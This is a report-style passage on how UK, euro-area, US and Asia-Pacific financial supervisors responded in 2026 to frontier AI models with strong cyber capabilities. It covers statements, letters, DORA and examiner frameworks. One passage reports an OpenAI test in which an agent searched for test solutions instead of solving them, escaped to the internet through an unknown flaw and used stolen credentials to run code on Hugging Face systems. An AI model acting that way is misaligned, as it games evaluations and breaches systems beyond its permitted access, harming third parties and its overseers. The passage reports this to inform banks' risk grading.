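In the UK, banks and their regulators work on such questions together in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). Representatives of the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance co-chair it. Its members come from banks, insurers and market infrastructure, and the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part. In April CMORG and its AI taskforce planned to discuss Mythos within two weeks, American Banker reported.

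CMORG published guidance in June. Crisanto and colleagues say its main message is to do established things faster, with the time to fix a flaw shrinking from weeks to days and sometimes hours. Buch put the guidance on her reading list in July, so a voluntary UK document became a reference for banks drawing up plans for the ECB.

She also listed two advisories from FS-ISAC, an organisation that financial firms use to share information about threats. One covers preparing for the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, and the other covers suppliers.

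Industry groups know what banks can realistically do, which testers usually don't. Their members must meet any new demand, so the groups have some reason to prefer measures that banks already have in place. Their guidance focuses on what a firm should do, and a supervisor would not normally consult it for the conditions of a test.

### Who could test for themselves

Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase had access from the launch of Project Glasswing, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were using the model by mid-April. The US Treasury's technology team was seeking access to look for software flaws.

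Access to Mythos was less clear outside the United States. At that month's international finance meetings in Washington, one European bank leader had only been promised a briefing, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported a plan to give UK financial institutions access in April, but CX Today later reported that some institutions in the UK and elsewhere were frustrated over access.

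On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name them. Press reports cited by Crisanto and colleagues named several, including the New York Stock Exchange, the payment network Swift and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, but did not name any financial supervisor. The ESRB complained that some EU member states still lacked access. Later that month, a US export-control directive interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

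Glasswing partners mainly scanned their own code, so even a bank with access was not running a capability evaluation in AISI's sense. A scan can show a bank where it is vulnerable, but it does not produce a success rate that a supervisor could compare with other results. The public release of Claude Fable 5 in June did not solve this problem, because the model's filters flagged nearly all attempts to build exploits in Anthropic's tests.

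OpenAI offered selected defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of the model it sold to the public. It planned to extend access to European businesses, governments, cyber authorities and the EU AI Office. Supervisors without access to the restricted models had to rely on AISI's posts, the developers' own reports, and guidance from cyber agencies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have since given outside evaluators much closer access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

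OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for a supervisor that can order changes, while METR can only report what it finds. A financial regulator gets that report at the same time as the public, after any redactions or delay.

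METR's earlier work shows how an evaluator can handle secret evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that a regulator can at least see which conclusions it cannot check. But if a redaction covered the scaffold or the computing power used in a cyber test, the regulator would lose the information it needs to apply the result to a bank.

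### No documented standing agreement

No AI institute has a documented standing agreement to give a sector regulator its evaluation results regularly. Crisanto and colleagues mention none in eleven jurisdictions, but they were surveying policy responses, not looking for such agreements. Authorities may also have unpublished arrangements. The UK comes closest, because the NCSC works with AISI and also sits on CMORG with the Bank of England and the FCA.

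The European Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027. This capacity would support the EU AI Office, which oversees the companies that supply general-purpose models, so bank supervisors would still need a way to get the results.

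## What did UK and EU financial supervisors ask of firms?

UK and euro-area authorities asked banks for much the same things in 2026. On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury described five areas in which firms should be acting against AI-enabled attacks. On 7 July Buch, writing for the ECB, gave the largest euro-area banks six areas to cover in an action plan.

| Area | UK joint statement | ECB letter |
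|---|---|---|
| Boards and budgets | Understand frontier AI risks, invest with the threat in mind, consider insurance | Check that budgets, staffing and tools are sufficient, and update the bank's limits on risk |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Assess and fix flaws faster, more often and at scale | Protect internet-facing systems first, and prepare for more frequent patches |
| Suppliers | Identify and manage risks from outside software and services, including open-source code | Check that suppliers are ready for faster patching, and reflect this in contracts |
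| Protection and detection | Control access, secure networks and data, consider AI-enabled defences | Watch logs and traffic more closely, divide networks into segments, use AI tools under human oversight |
| Recovery | Respond to disruption and recover quickly | Rehearse fast, large-scale attacks, including ones that use unknown flaws |

Banks have done most of these things for years, and Buch wrote that AI mainly increases the speed and scale of existing risks. The two documents differ more in what firms had to submit. UK banks did not have to submit anything, while large euro-area banks had 116 days to send their supervisors a plan.

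### The rules behind the UK statement

The UK authorities said in a footnote that they were not setting new expectations. In the main text, they wrote that firms "need to take action", in line with existing operational resilience rules, but did not cite any rule by number.

The main rules took effect in March 2022. The FCA's version is chapter 15A of SYSC, the part of its handbook on systems and controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has parallel rules.

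Under these rules, a firm first identifies its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption it could accept, including a maximum duration. It then maps the people, technology and suppliers that the service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

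Evidence about AI can change which scenarios count as plausible. Suppose a bank has set a 12-hour tolerance for card payments and has tested itself against the loss of one data centre. Its board may have dismissed the possibility of attackers exploiting unknown flaws in several systems on the same day. That decision is harder to defend now that the bank's regulators have said frontier models can find and exploit many flaws quickly. If the bank tests the new scenario and needs 30 hours to recover, it has to improve its systems.

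Firms must also record this work in a self-assessment that the board approves and supervisors can request. To check whether a bank acted on the May statement, an examiner could start by looking at which scenarios the bank has added since.

Chapter 15A covers banks, building societies, insurers, payment companies and the largest firms of other kinds. A small investment adviser has only the general duties in SYSC and the FCA's Principles for Businesses. The same statement can therefore imply different duties for different firms, which is why Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) recommends that each firm consider the SYSC requirements that apply to it.

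### If a UK firm did nothing

The authorities set no deadline, so no penalty would be automatic. A supervisor could raise the matter at a routine meeting, order a report from an outside expert at the firm's expense, or restrict the firm's business until it fixed the problem. It would probably fine the firm only after an attack or an outage.

The FCA's case against Tesco Bank is a useful precedent. In November 2016 attackers took £2.26 million in 48 hours, and in 2018 the FCA fined the bank £16.4 million. It based the case on the general principle that a firm must act with due skill, care and diligence. It also stressed that the bank had received a very specific warning about this type of attack, which it did not properly address until the attack had started.

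The May 2026 statement is much less specific. It does not identify any flaw or method of attack, so on its own it would be weaker evidence that a firm had ignored a foreseeable risk. It would matter more alongside something concrete, such as a supplier's notice about a serious flaw that the firm then did not fix for weeks.

Managers can also be personally liable. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB, another UK bank, a total of £48.65 million over a failed move to a new IT system. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failings in how he oversaw the supplier that ran the move. Supplier risk is one of the five areas in the 2026 statement, so the executive in charge of it has a reason to record what the firm did in response.

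### What the FCA heard from firms

In September the FCA reported on how firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. According to *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, a summary by the law firm TLT, the FCA published this review on 2 September, the same day the Bank of England published a companion article.

The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* is based on what firms told the regulator. The FCA did not say how many firms took part, how it chose them or which models they used, and it reported no tests of its own. Firms that already used frontier models probably had more to say than others, and any firm talking to its regulator has a reason to sound well prepared. The review is therefore good evidence that certain problems exist, but not of how common they are.

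Firms told the FCA that the value they got from a model depended more on its "harness" than on which model they used. The FCA uses this word for the tools, controls and human review around a model, so it covers more than the scaffold in a capability evaluation. Without a good harness, models produced many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or rank.

The next bottleneck was fixing the flaws. Experts threw out a substantial share of a model's findings, but the real ones still put considerable pressure on the staff who fix flaws and approve system changes. A bank that buys access to a better model may therefore find more flaws without reducing the number left unfixed.

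Firms also found that models could combine several lower-rated flaws into one serious attack, which undermines the common practice of patching flaws in order of severity rating. A bank that does this might fix an isolated "critical" flaw while leaving open two "medium" ones that together lead to its payment system. Several firms had started to give more weight to the damage a whole attack path could do.

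The FCA ended each part of the review with questions for firms, twelve in all. For example, it asked whether a firm can tell a plausible finding from an exploitable one, where its patching process would get held up, and whether it has asked key suppliers how they are preparing. It also suggested that firms separate observed risks and evidence about their own systems from more speculative scenarios. This is the closest either UK document comes to advising firms how to weigh a published evaluation.

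The disclaimer is broader than the one in May. It states that the review introduces no new "rules, guidance or regulatory expectations", although it appears under the heading "What we expect from firms". The FCA aimed the material mainly at small and medium-sized firms, which can use the questions as a free checklist. Supervisors can ask the same questions in meetings, and a firm that still has no answers a year later will find that hard to explain.

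The Bank of England also saw a need for central banks themselves to act. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) called on them to adapt quickly and cooperate internationally before a technology surprise tests financial stability.

### What the ECB wanted in the plans

The ECB sent the letter to the chief executive of each of the more than 100 banks it directly supervises. According to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), these banks include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. JPMorganChase had been able to use Claude Mythos Preview since April, but its European unit received the same request as banks that had never had access.

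Each plan had to contain concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. Only the plan was due by 31 October, although the headline on Pape's article gave that date as the deadline for banks to fix their gaps. Buch left each bank to propose its own dates for the work.

She was more specific about the order. Banks should first protect systems reachable from the internet, including third-party software and open-source components, and could then move on to cloud and internal systems. She also wanted banks to patch faster, detect attacks better, and check whether their supplier management still suited the new conditions. Longer-term work included replacing outdated technology and improving recovery.

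An annex suggests that banks assume attackers will get past their outer defences, and so limit how far an intruder can move inside the network. It also suggests that they review their risk appetite frameworks, in which a board sets how much risk it will accept, and add metrics such as how often the bank patches its software. Banks could also consider whether the new threat should affect their "origination policies", which usually means the standards for granting loans. For example, a bank might ask whether a borrower could survive a long cyber attack.

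Buch's instruction to close open inspection findings leaves banks less discretion, because some findings come with binding measures. If inspectors had already criticised a bank's patching, the bank could not argue that frontier AI had raised a new issue.

### What the ECB gave up in return

Buch moved the deadline for the ECB's annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 because security staff who are busy installing patches also have to answer their supervisor's questions. She also offered to consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case.

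These changes could even apply to weaknesses that the ECB had already told a bank to fix, especially if they were outside the letter's focus and fixing them required a lot of time from the bank's technology risk staff. For example, a bank might get more time to finish a reporting project while it replaced an old internet-facing server.

The relief means the ECB will get its yearly data on banks' technology risk five months late, just when it believes that risk is rising. The action plans may partly make up for the delay, but each bank writes its plan in its own way, so the plans will be harder to compare than answers to a standard questionnaire.

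### How DORA supports the request

Buch cited DORA without naming an article, but several of its provisions fit the letter. Article 5 makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Article 8 requires the bank to identify sources of that risk continuously and to assess the cyber threats relevant to its business.

The technical standards under DORA go further. They require banks to scan the systems behind critical or important functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week. Banks must also set deadlines for installing patches, but they can choose the length. If a bank's procedure allows 30 days to patch a serious flaw, and supervisors now believe that attackers could have a working exploit within hours, the supervisors can judge the procedure inadequate under the existing standards.

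The UK rules focus on whether a firm can keep a service within its tolerance, and largely leave the firm to decide how. DORA also has requirements on recovery, but it prescribes much more of the process, so a supervisor can point to a missing scan or an unrealistic patching deadline before anything has gone wrong.

The letter was not a formal ECB decision, so a bank that missed the deadline did not automatically face a penalty. The ECB could respond with a decision requiring the bank to present a plan for meeting its obligations by a set date. If the bank defied the decision, the ECB could impose a penalty for each day of delay.

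The ECB has gone through these stages before, on climate risk. In 2020 it published non-binding expectations. It later issued individual banks decisions with deadlines, and in November 2025 it imposed penalties totalling €187,650 on the Spanish bank ABANCA for missing a deadline. The ECB moved faster at the start with frontier AI, setting all banks the same deadline three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

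### Since 31 October

On 9 November the ECB reported to the euro area's finance ministers. According to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the ECB was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. Buch gave a similar account in a speech on 7 December, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Neither account gives the number of banks that met the deadline, describes the quality of the plans or mentions any penalty.

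The ECB has promised to compare all the plans and tell banks what it learns, and this feedback may matter more than the plans themselves. If the ECB praises a practice in some plans, such as patching internet-facing systems within two days, supervisors could come to expect the same of other banks. The annex's optional suggestions could then become harder to refuse without another letter from the ECB.

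A separate ECB review suggests that much work remains. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on 20 November that the ECB had found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. The figures come from the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, the ECB's regular assessment of each bank, which also helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. They are unlikely to reflect plans that had reached the ECB only three weeks earlier.

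The poor scores are more informative than the 92% share, which does not separate serious weaknesses from minor ones. Together, the two figures suggest that Buch's instruction on open findings affected most of the banks that received her letter. They also support the ECB's decision to write to all of them, since individual findings would have been enough if only a few banks had been weak.

Suppliers remain a harder problem, because a bank cannot patch a system that another company runs. Outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to ECB figures cited by EconoTimes. The same outlet reported on 4 December that HSBC, which has units under both UK and ECB supervision, was pausing non-mandatory system changes amid security warnings about AI and future threats to encryption. It is unclear whether any supervisor prompted the pause, but it would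 free staff for urgent work, much as the ECB's relief would.

### What the ESRB's warning can compel

The European Systemic Risk Board has two main instruments under its 2010 founding regulation, warnings and recommendations. It cannot give orders to a bank.

A recommendation has more force than a warning. Under Article 17 of the regulation, authorities that receive a recommendation must report what they have done about it and justify any inaction, but a warning carries no such duty. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board on systemic cyber risks* (2026) cites Articles 3, 16 and 18, which allow the board to issue warnings and make them public, but not Article 17.

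The warning mentions that in 2021 the board used the stronger instrument, a recommendation, to call for a common EU framework for responding to large cross-border cyber incidents. The authorities then set one up. The board could also have issued a recommendation on frontier AI, with specific tasks and dates, but a warning suited a threat that had become prominent only that spring, when the right tasks were still uncertain.

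Publication still gives the warning some weight, because publishing it requires two-thirds of the votes cast on the board, whose members include the heads of the EU's national central banks. Many of the people who approved the text lead institutions that supervise banks or help to do so, and they can act on it through their own powers.

Much of the text is for those authorities. The board wanted them to prioritise supervising technology risk, make sure banks' boards are committed to dealing with it, and cooperate more closely. It listed four areas in which frontier models weaken resilience: the time available to patch, the capability of defenders, dependence on a few AI and cloud providers, and the authorities' own ability to adjust their expectations and stress tests. It also recognised that banks facing too many patches might have to choose between staying exposed and testing the patches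 less.

In its warning, the board did not rate cyber risk on a scale such as "elevated" or "severe", and it set no threshold for further action. It promised to reassess the situation every quarter and consider other measures when needed, so a recommendation could follow.

The European Commission published an action plan on cyber security and AI on 7 July, the same day as the warning and Buch's letter.

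### How the ECB's wording reached smaller firms

The ECB's letter covered only the largest banks. DORA applies to about 20 kinds of financial firm, including insurers, fund managers and payment companies, most of which answer to national authorities. On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which promote consistent supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, addressed this wider group in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026).

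Parts of the ESAs' text come almost word for word from the earlier documents. The ESAs repeated Buch's instruction to close open findings and added that other authorities "may set their supervisory expectations accordingly". They took her advice on risk appetite frameworks from the annex to her letter and applied it to financial firms in general. They also adopted the ESRB's call for authorities to make sure boards are committed.

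This copying makes the demands more consistent, which is the ESAs' job, but it adds no new evidence.

The ESAs softened the demands for smaller firms. They "encourage" firms to adjust their processes and cite DORA's Article 4, which lets a firm take its size and risk into account. Their annex of examples adds no requirements, although its first example refers to the technical standard that already requires weekly scans of important systems. A small firm can treat the annex's advanced tools as optional, but its duties under that standard still apply.

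The ESAs have more direct powers over technology suppliers, whose systems banks cannot fix through their own action plans. DORA lets the ESAs oversee the providers that EU finance depends on most, such as large cloud companies. By July the ESAs had asked these providers how they were managing risks from frontier models, and expected to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. The ESAs can make recommendations to a provider and penalise it for withholding information. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to stop using a provider that has not dealt with a serious risk.

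Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has been more specific than the EU bodies about the source of the threat. A&O Shearman reports that BaFin has repeatedly warned banks about tools such as Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH. Naming products helps banks find the relevant evaluations, but such a list needs regular updating.

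## What did financial supervisors in the United States and elsewhere do?

The European unit of JPMorganChase had to send the ECB a plan against AI-enabled attacks, but there is no public record of a US federal regulator asking the parent company for one. Pape (2026) noted in late May, in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, that US regulators had set no formal expectations on the subject. In July, Pape described the ECB's letter as a preview of what US regulators might eventually demand.

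The most detailed federal document since then is a guide for bank examiners, which covers banks' own use of AI and imposes no requirements on them. Authorities in New York State and the Asia-Pacific region dealt more directly with the threat from attackers.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which include most of the largest US banks. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers AI in everyday banking, such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

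The title reflects Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September and which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The OCC published its framework before the 60 days were up. In a footnote, it defined super intelligence as the technologies that US law already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Even a simple program that predicts which borrowers will default could count under this definition, so the OCC was not claiming that banks have systems more intelligent than people.

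The OCC's framework has sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an examiner might check whether the bank has documented what an AI agent may do, which data it can reach and when a person should step in. The OCC distinguishes between a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. A bank might want a human in the loop for large payments and a human on the loop for sorting customer emails.

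The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to decide separately how much AI risk they will accept. Almost every suggestion in Morrison Foerster's summary uses "may" or "could".

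Banks will probably still read it closely. Morrison Foerster points out that it gives them insight into what examiners may consider, so a bank can prepare its answers. It will probably have less effect than the UK joint statement, which told firms they needed to act.

### Grading AI by consequence and autonomy

The OCC suggests that a bank grade each use of AI by what could go wrong, how much power the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication of the SI used". For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

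A model's result on ExploitBench or "The Last Ones" measures its technical ability at one kind of task. The OCC considers such ability a poor guide to the risk of a particular use, so capability scores have little role in its approach. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider, none of which is a capability test score. They include whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and what the system has permission to do.

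The approach makes sense for a bank's own systems, because the bank decides what they can access. If it uses GPT-6 Astra only to draft memos that staff check, the model's skill at breaking into browsers hardly matters. A bank can't control an attacker's model, so capability matters much more when a supervisor is assessing outside threats.

The OCC's approach works less well if a system can get around the limits on its access. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test on an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agent searched for the solutions to the test's tasks instead of solving them. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to run code on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

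OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, so an ordinary customer-service agent is much less likely to do this. But if a bank gives an agent a low risk grade because it has no access to the payment system, that grade is reliable only if the agent cannot break in. A capability evaluation could help the bank decide how strong the barrier needs to be, even if the bank doesn't use the score to set the initial grade.

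### What the Federal Reserve said and asked

On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) narrowed their guidance on model risk to exclude generative AI and AI agents. The guidance covers how banks should test and monitor the models they use for tasks such as estimating loan losses.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in a speech on 27 April. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technology might need a different approach. She expected banks to rely on their other risk-management practices.

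The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old guidance suited language models badly, but criticised the agencies for not replacing it. It also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the old guidance was legally a rule, even though the regulators had called it guidance. The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap left by the old guidance, but only for banks the OCC supervises.

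In the same speech, Bowman said that Mythos could help banks find their own weaknesses but that attackers could also misuse it. She said banks of all sizes were concerned about access to it. She promised that regulators would keep considering how to supervise such capabilities, but did not ask banks to do anything specific.

The OCC also warned in its half-yearly risk report, published on 7 May, that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks and making attacks easier to launch, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). US regulators therefore recognised the danger, even though they had not set formal expectations. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributed the lack of expectations to the view, signalled by regulators, that AI was changing too fast for definitive guidance, but added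 that banks still had to deal with the risks.

Bowman became more specific on 29 September, listing up-to-date inventories of equipment and software, login methods that resist phishing, tighter access controls, and sound processes for finding and patching flaws (鲍, *美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存，美联储敦促加强系统安全防护*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). She also wanted boards and managers to take an active part and supervision to reflect a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

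In July, Bowman had made a similar point about banks' own use of AI, arguing that what works for large institutions with complex uses "is not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses", according to ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026). That argument is weaker for defence against attackers, because a small bank with simple AI systems, or none, may still run the same vulnerable software as a large one.

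US regulators also paused some cyber examinations to give banks time to deal with flaws exposed by the newest models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Wallstreetcn. The ECB offered similar relief but set a deadline for action plans.

In October, Reuters reported that three leading US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they had AI agents in their cyber defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many banks received the questions or what would happen if a bank's answers were unsatisfactory.

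CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 are relevant to the question about Chinese technology, but Anand and colleagues do not report that regulators used them. A bank would also need information that a cyber evaluation does not cover, such as where its data go when it uses a model through the developer's own service.

Some binding US rules apply to an AI-enabled attack regardless of what regulators decide about AI. For example, banks must report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours. The regulators promised to tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators themselves have a data breach, but they made that promise in an unenforceable memo (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

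The federal government has also offered help. An executive order set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates efforts to find, confirm and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. Crisanto and colleagues report that the order also expands access to government cyber security tools for eligible operators, including banks. This help could be especially useful to small banks that cannot afford their own security researchers.

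### New York's guidance

New York went further than the federal regulators. On 21 May the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks, insurers and other financial firms, issued guidance for a "heightened cyber security threat environment". It covers reducing the number of ways into a firm's systems, detecting threats, and preparing to respond and recover.

Crisanto and colleagues explain that such an environment can arise when a developer releases a frontier model that materially changes cyber risk. The guidance therefore gives firms a reason to follow evaluations, but they have to judge which changes are material. That is easy for Mythos Preview but harder for Claude Mythos 5.1, because it improved on its predecessor at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. Crisanto and colleagues mention no score that would determine whether a change is material.

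The department also has a binding cyber security regulation, in force since 2017. It requires most covered firms to review their risk assessments at least once a year and to file an annual statement on whether they comply. If a firm left frontier AI out of its assessment after receiving the May guidance, an examiner could reasonably ask why.

### The limits on federal examiners

When an OCC examiner finds a serious weakness, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank must address. If the problem is severe or persists, the OCC can escalate to an enforcement action. Federal regulators have recently raised the threshold for using either.

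The OCC revised its policy on formal criticism to follow a joint final rule. Under the version of the rule that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025, examiners would reserve such criticism mainly for breaches of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. On 28 September 2026, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The Fed has also shifted its attention to material financial risk, and Bowman wants supervisors to prioritize problems that can cause a bank to fail.

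In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap policies that limit bank examiners. The senator warned that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled threats, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The regulators argue that a bank has limited time and staff, and that a long list of minor criticisms distracts it from the problems that could make it fail. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* also describes the revisions as making enforcement more proportionate and predictable. The OCC published its policy on matters requiring attention for the first time, so banks can see the standard that examiners apply. The OCC can still act against a large or complex bank over a practice that it would tolerate at a community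 bank.

These are reasonable aims, but a standard based on financial harm is hard to apply to cyber security. A badly underwritten loan portfolio usually gets worse gradually, so examiners can follow the losses, whereas an unpatched server may cost a bank nothing for years before an attacker suddenly gets in.

Suppose a bank takes 45 days to patch its internet-facing systems. An examiner who needs to show that this could materially harm the bank would have to explain how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do. A capability evaluation would be useful evidence, but the bank could reply that AISI's ranges, unlike its own network, had no defenders. Under DORA, a European supervisor could instead challenge the 45-day deadline directly.

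If US regulators issued fewer formal criticisms, they would also have fewer existing findings to refer to later. Claudia Buch could tell euro-area banks to resolve their open findings because ECB inspectors had already made them.

The senator's warning is still a prediction. No US examiner is publicly known to have dropped a concern about AI-enabled attacks because of the new policies, but such a case would be hard to discover because bank examinations are confidential.

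### Hong Kong's assumption of machine speed

On 2 June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent a circular to the banks it supervises. Crisanto and colleagues report that the HKMA reminded banks to review their cyber defences on the assumption that frontier models allow attacks of "machine scale and speed". The HKMA also encouraged them to include AI-driven attacks in their resilience planning and to improve how they respond to and recover from successful breaches, since these may become more likely.

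According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another on the same network. A bank that relies on an analyst to read an alert within an hour may already be too slow for the average intruder. On the HKMA's assumption, the bank might need software that automatically isolates infected computers, even though this will sometimes cut off healthy ones.

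This assumption, like the Five Eyes agencies' general advice, will not go out of date with each new test result. It is stricter than the public evidence requires, because no published evaluation has shown a model completing an attack on a defended bank at machine speed. This strictness is acceptable in a stress scenario, which helps a bank find which controls would fail and need not predict the most likely attack.

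The disadvantage is that the assumption has no obvious upper limit, so a bank that can contain an attack in ten minutes may not know whether it needs to do so in one minute. The HKMA is developing a new resilience testing framework with the industry, which could give banks a clearer target. It has also set up a task force of public and private experts to share threat information quickly.

### Australia and dependence on foreign models

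Australia's two main financial regulators acted early. On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, warned in a letter that models such as Mythos would increase the probability, speed and scale of attacks. On 8 May, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) called for faster patching, fewer exposed systems and tests of whether key controls still worked, all in proportion to a firm's size and complexity.

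Neither letter is a new rule, but both regulators can rely on existing duties. APRA's binding standard on information security has been in force since 2019. In 2022, in a case brought by ASIC, the Federal Court found that the financial advice company RI Advice had breached its licence obligations by failing to manage cyber risk adequately. ASIC's letter makes it harder for a firm to claim that it did not know the threat had changed.

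In a speech on 24 June, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey called on firms to respond more urgently. APRA also raised a concern about "sovereign access". Australian firms depend on AI from companies abroad, so a foreign government's decision could interrupt an important process at an Australian bank.

On 12 June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign users. The US government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could let people use it to find software flaws. Before lifting the controls on 1 July, it allowed about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. An Australian bank that had started checking its software with Fable 5 would have lost access for 19 days.

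Cyber evaluations can show that a model would be a valuable defensive tool, but they do not measure the risk that a bank will lose access to it. A regulator that encourages banks to adopt AI-enabled defences based on such scores therefore also has to ask what a bank will do if it loses the model.

A bank could keep an open-weight model as a backup, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy the bank has already downloaded. But open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Some of the strongest open models are also Chinese, so a bank with US operations might have to explain its choice to the US regulators who were asking about Chinese-developed technology.

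APRA and ASIC later held roundtables with the industry. In August, they published what they had learned, with a checklist for boards and executives. APRA also encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share their findings with others. Sharing could partly make up for the uneven access to Mythos, although a bank may hesitate to tell competitors about flaws in its systems.

### Japan's request and New Zealand's expectations

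Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan jointly sent financial institutions a formal request to take short-term measures in response to frontier AI. The finance minister, who is also responsible for financial services, called for faster patching and better preparation for incidents. The authorities had earlier brought together banks, technology firms and government agencies to discuss the threat.

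A request is less forceful than an order, but a Japanese bank that ignored one would have to explain itself to its supervisor. The short-term focus also suits the evidence, because AISI took less than three months to sharply revise its estimate of how fast cyber ability is growing, and measures based on one set of results may soon need revision. Crisanto and colleagues do not give an end date for the Japanese measures, and without one, banks could end up treating a temporary response as a permanent standard.

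On 15 October, six months after the Mythos announcement, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and the Financial Markets Authority, which regulates conduct, set out expectations on cyber risk from frontier AI. Their announcement, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *RBNZ and FMA outline supervisory expectations on cyber and AI risks* (2026), covers increased cyber risk, governance, and reliance on outside suppliers, but does not name any model or evaluation.

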